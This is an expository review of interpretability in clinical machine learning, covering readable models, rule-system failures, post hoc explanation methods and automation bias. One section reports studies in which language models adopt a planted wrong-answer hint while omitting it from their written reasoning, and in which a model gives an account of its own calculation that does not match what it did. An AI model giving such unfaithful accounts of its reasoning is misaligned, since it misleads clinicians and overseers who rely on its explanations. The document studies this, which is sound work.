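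This was because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. The records therefore showed these patients' risk of death with intensive care, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know the risk without it, which is much higher for asthma patients. Caruana (2022) said in a talk that the model is fine for a health insurer, which only has to forecast deaths under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

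An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so a model would score better by predicting a low risk for asthma patients. A randomised trial, the test London prefers, could have revealed it, but possibly only after hospitals had sent asthma patients home.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but worried that they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a weight that anyone could see and change.

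Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their GA²M on data from 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also showed similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not noticed.

A clinician can repair such a model by hand. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) uses an editing tool to set the effect of asthma to zero and smooth a sudden rise in risk between ages 86 and 87. It calls the asthma edit conservative because asthma arguably should raise the risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests instead adding an input that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining the model, after which the asthma term would probably show an increased risk.

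Deleting a term does not always remove its influence, because other inputs may carry the same information. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine to identify survey respondents who had had a heart attack. Its sensitivity was 12.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Because the model was readable, the researchers could see how sex affected its predictions, for instance through interactions with age and smoking. Setting every term that involved sex to zero still left a gap of 4.3 points. Using separate thresholds for men and women reduced the gap to 1.3 points, and worked equally well on an opaque model.

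### How much accuracy a readable model costs

On tabular clinical data, models that a person can read are often only slightly less accurate than more complex ones. The table below gives AUROCs from Caruana and colleagues and from Bin Tareaf and colleagues, who compared ten models on data from 442,067 people.

| Task | Logistic regression | Additive model with pairs | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
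| Death from pneumonia (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Readmission within 30 days (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Past heart attack (Bin Tareaf and colleagues) | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.844 |

The pneumonia row leaves out neural networks. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so they performed about as well as the additive model.

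For heart attacks, the choice of inputs affected performance far more than the choice of model. The full survey asked whether the person had ever had a chest CT scan and whether they had ever been told they had angina or coronary heart disease. Answers to both questions often result from a diagnosis. Using them is leakage because a screening tool should find people before anyone has diagnosed them. Removing both questions lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, while the gap between the best and worst of the ten models was less than 0.005.

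Models with similar AUROCs can disagree about individual patients. The additive model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models, but only 0.83 with those of two large pretrained models that ranked patients about equally well overall.

Results outside medicine are similar. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) summarises a benchmark of 20 datasets in which additive models were competitive with five opaque ones. But opaque models sometimes do better. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive one 0.900. Given 1,000 pairs of one person with the outcome and one without, the opaque model would rank about 17 more pairs correctly. Random forests with about a million parameters also beat the intensive care scores from GroupFasterRisk.

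Short rules can lose much more accuracy, partly because they replace measurements with categories. When Caruana and colleagues gave their pneumonia model age ranges and other categories chosen by medical experts instead of exact values, its AUROC fell by about 0.01. Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, mainly studied rules attached to opaque models, but they also tested the rules alone on five small datasets. On breast cancer, the rules were 94.4% accurate and the best opaque model was 96.4% accurate. On heart disease, the rules reached 74.3% and the best opaque model 80.9%, though another opaque model reached only 63.5%.

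On chronic kidney disease, the rules reached 62% accuracy and a random forest 100%. The rule-learning algorithm seems to have failed on this dataset, since the rules' accuracy and F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, are both close to what a program would get by declaring every patient ill. The gap is therefore probably weak evidence about readable models in general.

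None of these results carries over to images or free text. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* claims only that GA²Ms are competitive on problems with a moderate number of meaningful inputs. The brightness of one pixel in an X-ray is not meaningful in the way that a patient's age is, so a curve of its effect would not help a reader. The pneumonia model used chest X-rays only through findings, such as a collapsed lung, that someone had already identified. Barnett's mammogram model, by contrast, works on the image itself. Grote treats any loss of accuracy from this design as unknown, but Barnett and colleagues compared the model with an opaque network trained on the same data and found no loss in classifying the edges of lesions.

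Matching an opaque model can also make an additive model harder to read. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues show only the six largest for each patient. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top six terms were all for drugs that suggested aggressive chemotherapy. Together they added 1.54 to the log odds, but going from the average risk of 8.9% to 93% takes an increase of 4.86, so more than two-thirds of the increase came from terms that were not shown.

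### What MYCIN's rules left out

A person can read a rule without knowing why it is there. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system from Stanford, used several hundred if-then rules to identify the bacteria behind an infection and recommend drugs. When prompted for information, a doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule that needed it. A doctor who did this when asked whether a patient was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences) saw a rule about suppressed immunity. Typing "WHY" again brought up a rule about steroids, and a third "WHY" brought up one linking steroids to three kinds of bacteria that can cause meningitis.

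These answers were faithful because they were the rules the program used. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes what happened when Clancey tried to teach medical students with them. One rule says not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. The reason is that the drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN contained only the age limit and the prohibition. Its steroid rule likewise left out the fact that steroids weaken the immune system, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection.

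Leaving out the reasons did not affect MYCIN's advice in ordinary cases, because the steps between the premise and the conclusion are the same for every patient, but the reasons matter in unusual cases. Clancey observes in an earlier version of the article, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), that an expert can break a rule in a difficult case by thinking about its justification. If tetracycline were the only drug likely to save a child's life, a doctor who knew that the danger was stained teeth would prescribe it, while someone who knew only the rule would have no basis for doing so.

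The rules also obscured how MYCIN went about a diagnosis. The order of conditions within a rule affected which question came first, and the rule writers never recorded their reasons for that order. The order of the rules themselves depended only on when someone typed them in. People who had not written the rules found them hard to modify.

Clancey found that doctors often could not explain rules that they believed and followed, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he describes explanations of rules as design rationales that people construct afterwards. Writing these explanations down helps later readers interpret and improve a rule, but doesn't establish that it is correct.

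Additive models also show exactly what they do, but not why. The pneumonia model's age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may be related to retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an artefact.

### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Even a medically sound rule can fail, because it depends on the software around it. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The alert suggested a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) report in *Analysis of clinical decision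 support system malfunctions* that they discovered the fault only in February 2013, when one of them happened to demonstrate the alert and it failed to appear.

The failure was hard to see because it was gradual. Patients who already took amiodarone kept the old code and continued to trigger alerts. New patients had the new code, but they were not due for an alert until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell. Wright and colleagues estimate that 9,774 alerts were missing by the end, about 29% of the expected number. A person who read the rule in plain English during those three years would have found nothing wrong with it.

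They then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared over time. An alert that recommended lead tests for two-year-olds had not appeared for 850 days. Someone, apparently by accident, had added conditions about sex and smoking status without specifying which values should count. The software treated such conditions as false, so the rule could never apply. The error suppressed an estimated 176,708 alerts, though the same child could account for many of them.

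Users quickly complain about excessive alerts, but they rarely notice missing ones. In a survey of 29 chief medical information officers, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and user reports were the most common way of discovering them. The respondents were not a representative sample, but other evidence suggests that the problem is widespread. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, which involved both false and missing alerts.

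### How readable rules interact

Reading rules one at a time does not show how they interact, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. The Brigham's 201 alerts form 20,100 pairs. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mayo Clinic had about 1,500 alerts that interrupt the user's work. Those form more than 1.1 million pairs, too many to check by reading.

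Rules often interact through components they share. At the Brigham, alerts relied on a separate service to classify drugs. After a server restart, the service listed no drugs as preventing blood clots, so an alert recommended these drugs for heart patients who were already taking them. On another occasion, programmers cleaned up the code that processed all the reminders, without intending to change what it did. The system then produced 1.24 million alerts instead of the expected 381,000, and a healthy two-month-old boy's record showed many suggestions, including mammograms and Pap smears.

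Rules can also interfere with one another when everything works as designed. Suppose the hospital with the invented sepsis alert adds two rules. One treats a lactate result as missing once it is more than six hours old, because old results can mislead. The other treats missing results as normal, because doctors tend not to order tests for patients who look well. Each rule is defensible, but together they treat a high lactate result from seven hours ago as normal. If the patient now has low blood pressure, the estimated risk is 10% instead of 40%, and no alert appears.

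*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013, dating from the 1980s) explains why uncertainty makes this problem worse. People liked rule-based systems because they could add or delete a rule without rewriting the others. The paper calls this syntactic modularity and distinguishes it from semantic modularity, which means that each rule remains correct whatever other rules are present. Rules that are certain, as in geometry, have both properties, but rules that only make a conclusion more likely usually have only syntactic modularity.

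In MYCIN, each uncertain rule had a fixed number for how much its evidence should change the belief in a conclusion. No single number is right for low blood pressure in the invented alert, because low blood pressure multiplies the odds of sepsis by 2.1 if lactate is normal and by 3.8 if lactate is high. The strength of a rule can also depend on facts that seem unrelated to it. High lactate is evidence of sepsis, but much weaker evidence once the doctor learns that the patient has just had a seizure. Someone who adds a rule about seizures should therefore revisit the rule about lactate, although the software will run without an error if they don't.

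Wright and colleagues recommend testing existing rules as well as new ones after every change, and monitoring how often each alert appears. Monitoring can also catch problems that start outside the software. In April 2023, one of Mayo Clinic's alerts suddenly began appearing much more often. The alert warns staff when a patient's isolation precautions do not match the patient's infection. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it, but the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at around that time.

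## Explaining an output after the model has produced it

An opaque model has no rules or curves that a clinician can usefully read, so developers often add a post hoc explanation. This is an account of the model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method or written by the model itself. The explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. An unfaithful explanation can still make good medical sense, so a clinician who sees only the explanation may have no way to tell that it is unfaithful.

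### Shapley values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a prediction among the model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. The software starts from a reference prediction, reveals the patient's inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. That change can depend on which inputs came earlier, so the software averages over every possible order. The value for input *i* is

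φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is a set of inputs that doesn't include *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The sum runs over every possible *S*. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

The invented sepsis alert gives a patient with high lactate and low blood pressure a risk of 40%. The reference patient has neither finding and a risk of 5%. Two inputs have only two possible orders.

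| Order | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 10 points (5% to 15%) | 25 points (15% to 40%) |
| Blood pressure first | 30 points (10% to 40%) | 5 points (5% to 10%) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 points | 15 points |

SHAP therefore attributes 20 of the 35 points to lactate and 15 to blood pressure. Each figure includes half of the 20 points that come from the combination of the two, but SHAP does not show this.

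A different model, in which high lactate always adds 20 points and low blood pressure always adds 15, would get the same explanation for this patient. But if the lactate returns to normal, the additive model's predicted risk falls to 20%, while the invented alert's falls to 10%. A doctor who reads "lactate: +20" as the effect of lactate on the alert will therefore underestimate it by 10 points. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a similar example with three inputs, which all get equal values although changing either of the two that interact has twice the effect of changing the third.

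The method in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) can report the interaction separately. This patient's explanation would be 10 points for lactate, 5 for blood pressure and 20 for the pair, matching the model's formula. But Epic's 66 inputs form 2,145 pairs, too many for anyone to read at the bedside. Interactions can also be scored in more than one way, because the usual axioms do not determine a unique score for them, as *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains.

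Even ordinary SHAP values depend on what the software assumes about inputs it treats as unknown, a choice that clinicians rarely see. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive explanation has three desirable properties: the attributions add up to the prediction, a missing input gets an attribution of zero, and an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes as given *v*(*S*), the value assigned to the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are known. Someone still has to choose the assumption used to calculate it.

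Suppose that of every 100 patients, 60 have neither high lactate nor low blood pressure, 20 have only high lactate, 10 have only low blood pressure and 10 have both. Their average risk is 11%, which SHAP software would normally use as its reference.

| Reference and treatment of unrevealed inputs | Lactate | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with neither finding (5%) | 20 | 15 |
| Average patient (11%), unrevealed input drawn from all patients | 15 | 14 |
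| Average patient (11%), unrevealed input drawn from patients who share the revealed finding | 13.7 | 15.3 |

In the last row, blood pressure becomes more important than lactate. Half the patients with low blood pressure also have high lactate, so knowing that a patient's blood pressure is low already provides a lot of information about their lactate. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP as in the last row, but they allow the approximation in the middle row to make the calculation easier. A screen that names "the most important factor" could therefore show either finding for the same patient and model.

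### LIME, saliency maps and counterfactuals

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model to an opaque model's behaviour on records similar to one patient's. LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the opaque model on each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a short linear formula to the results and presents the coefficients as the explanation.

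The invented alert has only four possible records. If each changed finding halves a record's weight, the fitted formula gives lactate 23 points and blood pressure 18. Together they total about 42, more than the 35 points to be explained. With equal weights, the coefficients are 20 and 15. As the weights favour records close to the patient more strongly, the coefficients approach 30 and 25, the exact effects of removing each finding alone. None of these weightings is correct. With real models, LIME also samples the altered records at random, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a different sample can produce a different explanation for the same patient.

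Saliency maps mark the parts of an image that most affected the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a diagnosis would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Grad-CAM does the same for the patterns detected in a late layer of the network, so it highlights broader regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network and usually produces a crisp picture. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank reference to the actual input. It also works on tabular data, and for the invented alert's formula it again gives 20 and 15.

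A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. A bright patch over the heart on a chest X-ray could mean that the network reacted to the heart's size, its outline or a pacemaker.

Counterfactual explanations describe the smallest change to the input that would reverse the output. For the patient with a 40% risk, the risk would be 10% with a normal lactate or 15% with normal blood pressure, so either change would cancel the alert. Both statements are exactly true of the model, and together they show that the alert requires both findings, which is not apparent from the SHAP values.

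Another weakness of counterfactuals is that an opaque model with many inputs may have hundreds of them for one patient. The methods that generate them also often struggle to find clinically plausible changes, according to *Counterfactual Modeling With Fine-Tuned LLMs for Health Intervention Design*. Even a plausible change only shows what would alter the model's output. In the invented example, a drug that raises blood pressure would stop the alert without treating the infection.

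### Testing explanations by scrambling the model

If an explanation depends on what the model has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn, and compared the resulting saliency maps with those from properly trained networks.

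Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised the model's layers. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers they randomised. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original.

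The problem also occurs with medical images. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* describes a label-shuffling test on 148 retinal photographs used to diagnose glaucoma. Maps from networks trained on correct labels should have had little in common with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. For guided backpropagation and one other method, however, the median correlations between the two sets of maps were near or above 0.50 in two types of network, and reached 0.75 in one case. The researchers discarded both methods.

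*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* reports that randomising the last block of the network changed the predicted disease for between a third and two thirds of the images, yet one method's explanation maps still correlated with the originals at above 0.93. A veterinarian using those maps would see almost the same explanation for a different diagnosis.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. It may have failed earlier partly because, in a picture of a single bird, all maps that trace the bird look similar. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, since the map can depend on the model's parameters and still misrepresent how the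 model used the image.

### Testing explanations by deleting inputs

Another test is to delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highly and run the model again. If the ranking is accurate, the prediction should change a lot, and deleting the low-ranked inputs should change it little.

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined both measures in one score. They used American hospital records to train three kinds of neural network on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. As a control, they included an "explanation" that ranked the inputs at random.

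SHAP beat the random ranking in all nine combinations of model and task, while LIME lost to it in three. Integrated gradients beat it every time and beat SHAP in seven combinations. LIME may have done poorly because it learned from only 200 altered records per patient, but using more would have made it slower. Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining all 137,778 cases in the mortality data would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 with SHAP. These running times are a bigger obstacle to routine checks of a whole patient population than to explaining one alert.

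Other comparisons put LIME ahead of SHAP. *SMILE* (2026) describes a test on CT scans that kept only the regions each method marked as important. The model's confidence fell by an average of 36.4% with LIME's regions and 48.1% with SHAP's, where a smaller fall is better. An explainer that the developers built into a similar network did best, with a fall of 30.2%. *ProfileXAI* (2025) also reports a slightly lower error for LIME than for SHAP on heart disease data, 0.30 against 0.36, but the errors varied so much between patients that the difference means little.

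How faithful an explanation is depends at least as much on the data as on the explanation method. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports faithfulness on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on house prices, but they scored only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports that random masks sometimes outperformed established saliency methods on brain scans and chest X-rays. A vendor's statement that its product "uses SHAP" is therefore poor evidence that the explanations are faithful. A hospital would need test results for the actual model on patients similar to its own.

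Even then, someone has to decide what the explanation is meant to show. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces conflicts between faithfulness tests to this choice, to the comparisons each test makes and to the way it combines them. In the invented alert, the SHAP values of 20 and 15 are exactly right if they are meant only to add up to the 35-point rise, but each is wrong by 10 points if they are meant to predict the effect of removing one finding.

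### Whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful

A language model can explain itself in fluent medical prose. Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this text is not enough to make a model interpretable. The paper does not expect a chain of thought to describe every internal calculation, but counts it as faithful only if it identifies the factors that determined the answer and correctly describes how they did so.

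A language model's explanation of an answer can differ from how it calculated that answer. Researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers of about that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one.

Medical researchers often overlook the possibility that a model's chain-of-thought doesn't faithfully reflect how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and in 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI, the central claims depended on the reasoning being faithful.

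In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each reasoning step, the models had to quote the part of the question that the step relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

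Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 questions. They found that 23.3% of the clinical concepts the models cited changed the answer when removed. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often use shortcuts to reach correct answers and rationalise them afterwards.

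Neither result shows that most of the stated reasons were false. A patient with sepsis may have a fever, low blood pressure, high lactate and bacteria in the blood, and a doctor who relied on all four would still reach the same diagnosis if any one of them were missing. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting single steps gives only a lower bound on their influence. Redundant evidence could also explain why correct answers scored lower, because easy questions probably contain more of it.

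One of the models that Bolla and colleagues tested gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs on the unchanged question. Some of its answers would therefore have changed without any deletion, but their score does not subtract those changes. In their worked example, they also count DiGeorge syndrome as a concept that drove the answer, although it does not appear in the case history they print.

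Planted hints provide stronger evidence because the researchers know what changed the answer. In each question, Afolabi and colleagues included a line that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others.

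Barez and colleagues report similar results for earlier models outside medicine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Still, a model that adopts a planted answer and then supports it only with clinical arguments has left out the main cause of its answer. The same could happen in a hospital if a referral letter already names a diagnosis, and a doctor would want to know that the system's seemingly independent opinion came from the letter.

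Models have become less sensitive to some other influences. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 favoured an answer position if it had always been the correct one in the examples they saw. This could lower accuracy by as much as 36% without being mentioned in the explanations. Afolabi and colleagues found almost no such effect in the newer models.

A doctor can't detect unfaithful reasoning by checking whether it is medically correct. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, so testers have to change something and see whether the answer changes. For systems that read images, *A Rationale-Conditioned Image-Contrast Audit of OCT Dependence in Vision-Language Models* proposes keeping the written rationale and replacing the eye scan with a plain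 grey picture. If the prediction hardly changes, the model is making little direct use of the scan once it has the rationale, although the scan may have influenced the rationale.

### Turning SHAP values into prose

Some developers use a language model to explain a different model. *From Explainability to Action* (Kandala, Moharir and Nayak, 2025) describes the gap between SHAP and clinical practice as a translation problem. It treats the output of SHAP and LIME as "technically faithful" and proposes that a language model turn it into a clinical narrative. Given how LIME performed against random rankings, such output is not always reliable enough to be worth using this way.

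Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, built a system that predicts whether intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. SHAP scores the inputs, and ordinary code ranks them and notes whether each one raises or lowers the predicted risk. A language model then writes a summary from this list, the patient's notes, a medical terminology and a table of clinical thresholds. In the published example, the summary attributes the patient's risk partly to poor kidney function and low oxygen, which it describes as probably due to fluid in the lungs.

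The narratives scored 0.807 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.558 for a plain text version of the SHAP values. Another language model gave these scores, and no clinicians took part. Nearly all of the improvement was in how plausible, useful and easy to understand the text seemed. Faithfulness barely differed, at 0.761 for the narratives and 0.753 for the SHAP text.

The prose can also hide where a statement came from. SHAP can show that low oxygen raised the predicted risk, but not that fluid in the lungs was the cause, because the risk model doesn't calculate that. The language model must have taken the diagnosis from the notes or from general medical knowledge. The diagnosis may well be right, but it isn't a reason for the score. The instructions to the language model also forbid any mention of SHAP or the model's internal mechanics, so the reader has little help distinguishing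 such additions from the reasons for the score.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the system's language model also sometimes added information that was in none of its sources. A smaller version sometimes stated that patients were receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when they were not. A clinician could catch that error by looking at the drug chart, but has no similar record for checking the description of a score.

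### Rudin's argument against post hoc explanation

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. An explanation that matched everything the original model computes would be equivalent to the model, and the hospital could use it instead. Hatherley and colleagues accept in their 2026 defence that post hoc explanations are approximations, but deny that this makes them useless. They argue that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that human experts' explanations often do not match the mental processes behind their judgments.

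Rudin's argument is sound for an explanation meant to reproduce the whole model, but weaker for an explanation of one output, which can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, "With a normal lactate, this patient's risk would be 10%" is exactly true of the invented alert but could not replace it. SHAP and integrated gradients both beat random rankings in every combination that Fan and colleagues tried. This contradicts the stronger claim, which Hatherley and colleagues attribute to some critics, that any match between explanation and model is a matter of chance.

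An explanation that approximates the model will be wrong for some patients, and it doesn't show which ones. If an interpretable model predicts equally well, as often happens with tabular data, a hospital gains little by accepting that risk.

### "Fool's gold" and "false hope"

Boris Babic and colleagues call post hoc explanations "fool's gold" that offers only "ersatz" understanding. In their view, the explanations are rationalisations that satisfy people's wish to engage with a system without helping them understand it. Hatherley and colleagues reply that understanding can be functional, meaning that a person understands a system to some degree if they can predict how changing the input will change its output. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which post hoc explanations made people better at predicting this.

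This reply rebuts the general claim and provides a test that some explanations fail. A doctor who uses the SHAP values to predict the effect of a normal lactate will say 20% when the answer is 10%, while a doctor with the counterfactual will get it right. Babic's charge fits language-model rationales better. A reader of an explanation that omits the planted hint will expect the answer to depend on the patient's symptoms, when it depends on the hint.

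Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues wrote of the "false hope" of current approaches to explainable AI in health care. Hatherley and colleagues cite them for the objection that an explanation is not a justification. Hatherley's group accepts this objection but argues that explanations can still help clinicians justify their own decisions when combined with information about the system's reliability, design and training data.

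Most of the justification then comes from that other information. The explanation can still help a doctor who disagrees with the model, though a plain list of inputs would often help as much. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which radiologists detected lung lesions more accurately with saliency maps. This is evidence that the maps are useful, which only experiments with clinicians can establish, but not that they are faithful to the model's reasoning.

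The critics' case is strongest when people use explanations to certify that a model has no hidden faults. Hatherley and colleagues cite, and do not dispute, research in which post hoc explanations failed to reveal that models were relying on spurious correlations. Checking that explanations look sensible for a few patients does not replace testing the model on a large number of patients.

Hatherley and colleagues ask why post hoc explanations should meet a higher standard than human ones, which are also often biased and encourage overconfidence. One reason is that a higher standard is achievable. A consultant can't forget a lactate result and reassess the patient without it, but a developer can remove the result from a model's input, run the model again, and repeat this test thousands of times before any patient depends on the model.

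## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice

An explanation can match a model's calculation exactly and still not help the clinician who reads it. It benefits patients when it leads clinicians to follow correct advice more often, and wrong advice less often, than they would with the advice alone. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) calls the ability to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice "appropriate reliance".

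An explanation can change clinicians' accuracy without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose it only makes advice more persuasive, so that clinicians become 10 percentage points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. If the system is right in 90 of 100 cases, they follow nine more correct recommendations and one more wrong one, and their accuracy rises by 8 points. If only 40 of 100 hypothetical sepsis alerts are true, they follow four more true alerts and six more false ones, and their accuracy falls by 2 points.

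### Trust, satisfaction and average accuracy

Many studies collect clinicians' opinions of explanations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about three explanations of one prediction that a patient's heart failure would worsen. Most preferred SHAP because its chart was easy to read. This preference is useful to designers, but it doesn't show that SHAP would help anyone notice a wrong prediction, because the participants made no treatment decisions.

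Trust can also change without a change in decisions. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with advice explained by a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Highlighted text earned the most trust, but diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. Accuracy had little room to differ, since the doctors were right 97.5% of the time with a more reliable version of the system and 95.5% with a less reliable one.

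Lower trust does not necessarily protect patients either. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, clinicians reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Half the participants trusted false diagnoses across all the explanation methods.

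Average accuracy is a better measure, but it depends on how often the advice is right, as the sepsis example shows. In the extreme case of *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the experiment used only correct advice, so a participant who accepted all of it without reading it would have had a perfect score.

### Automation bias without explanations

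Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured automation bias without explanations, which gives a baseline for judging whether explanations reduce it. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggestion supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

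| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Nobody read the images without a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments like this one as a signal that needs confirmation.

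*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a small comparison in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 without AI to 14 with it, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

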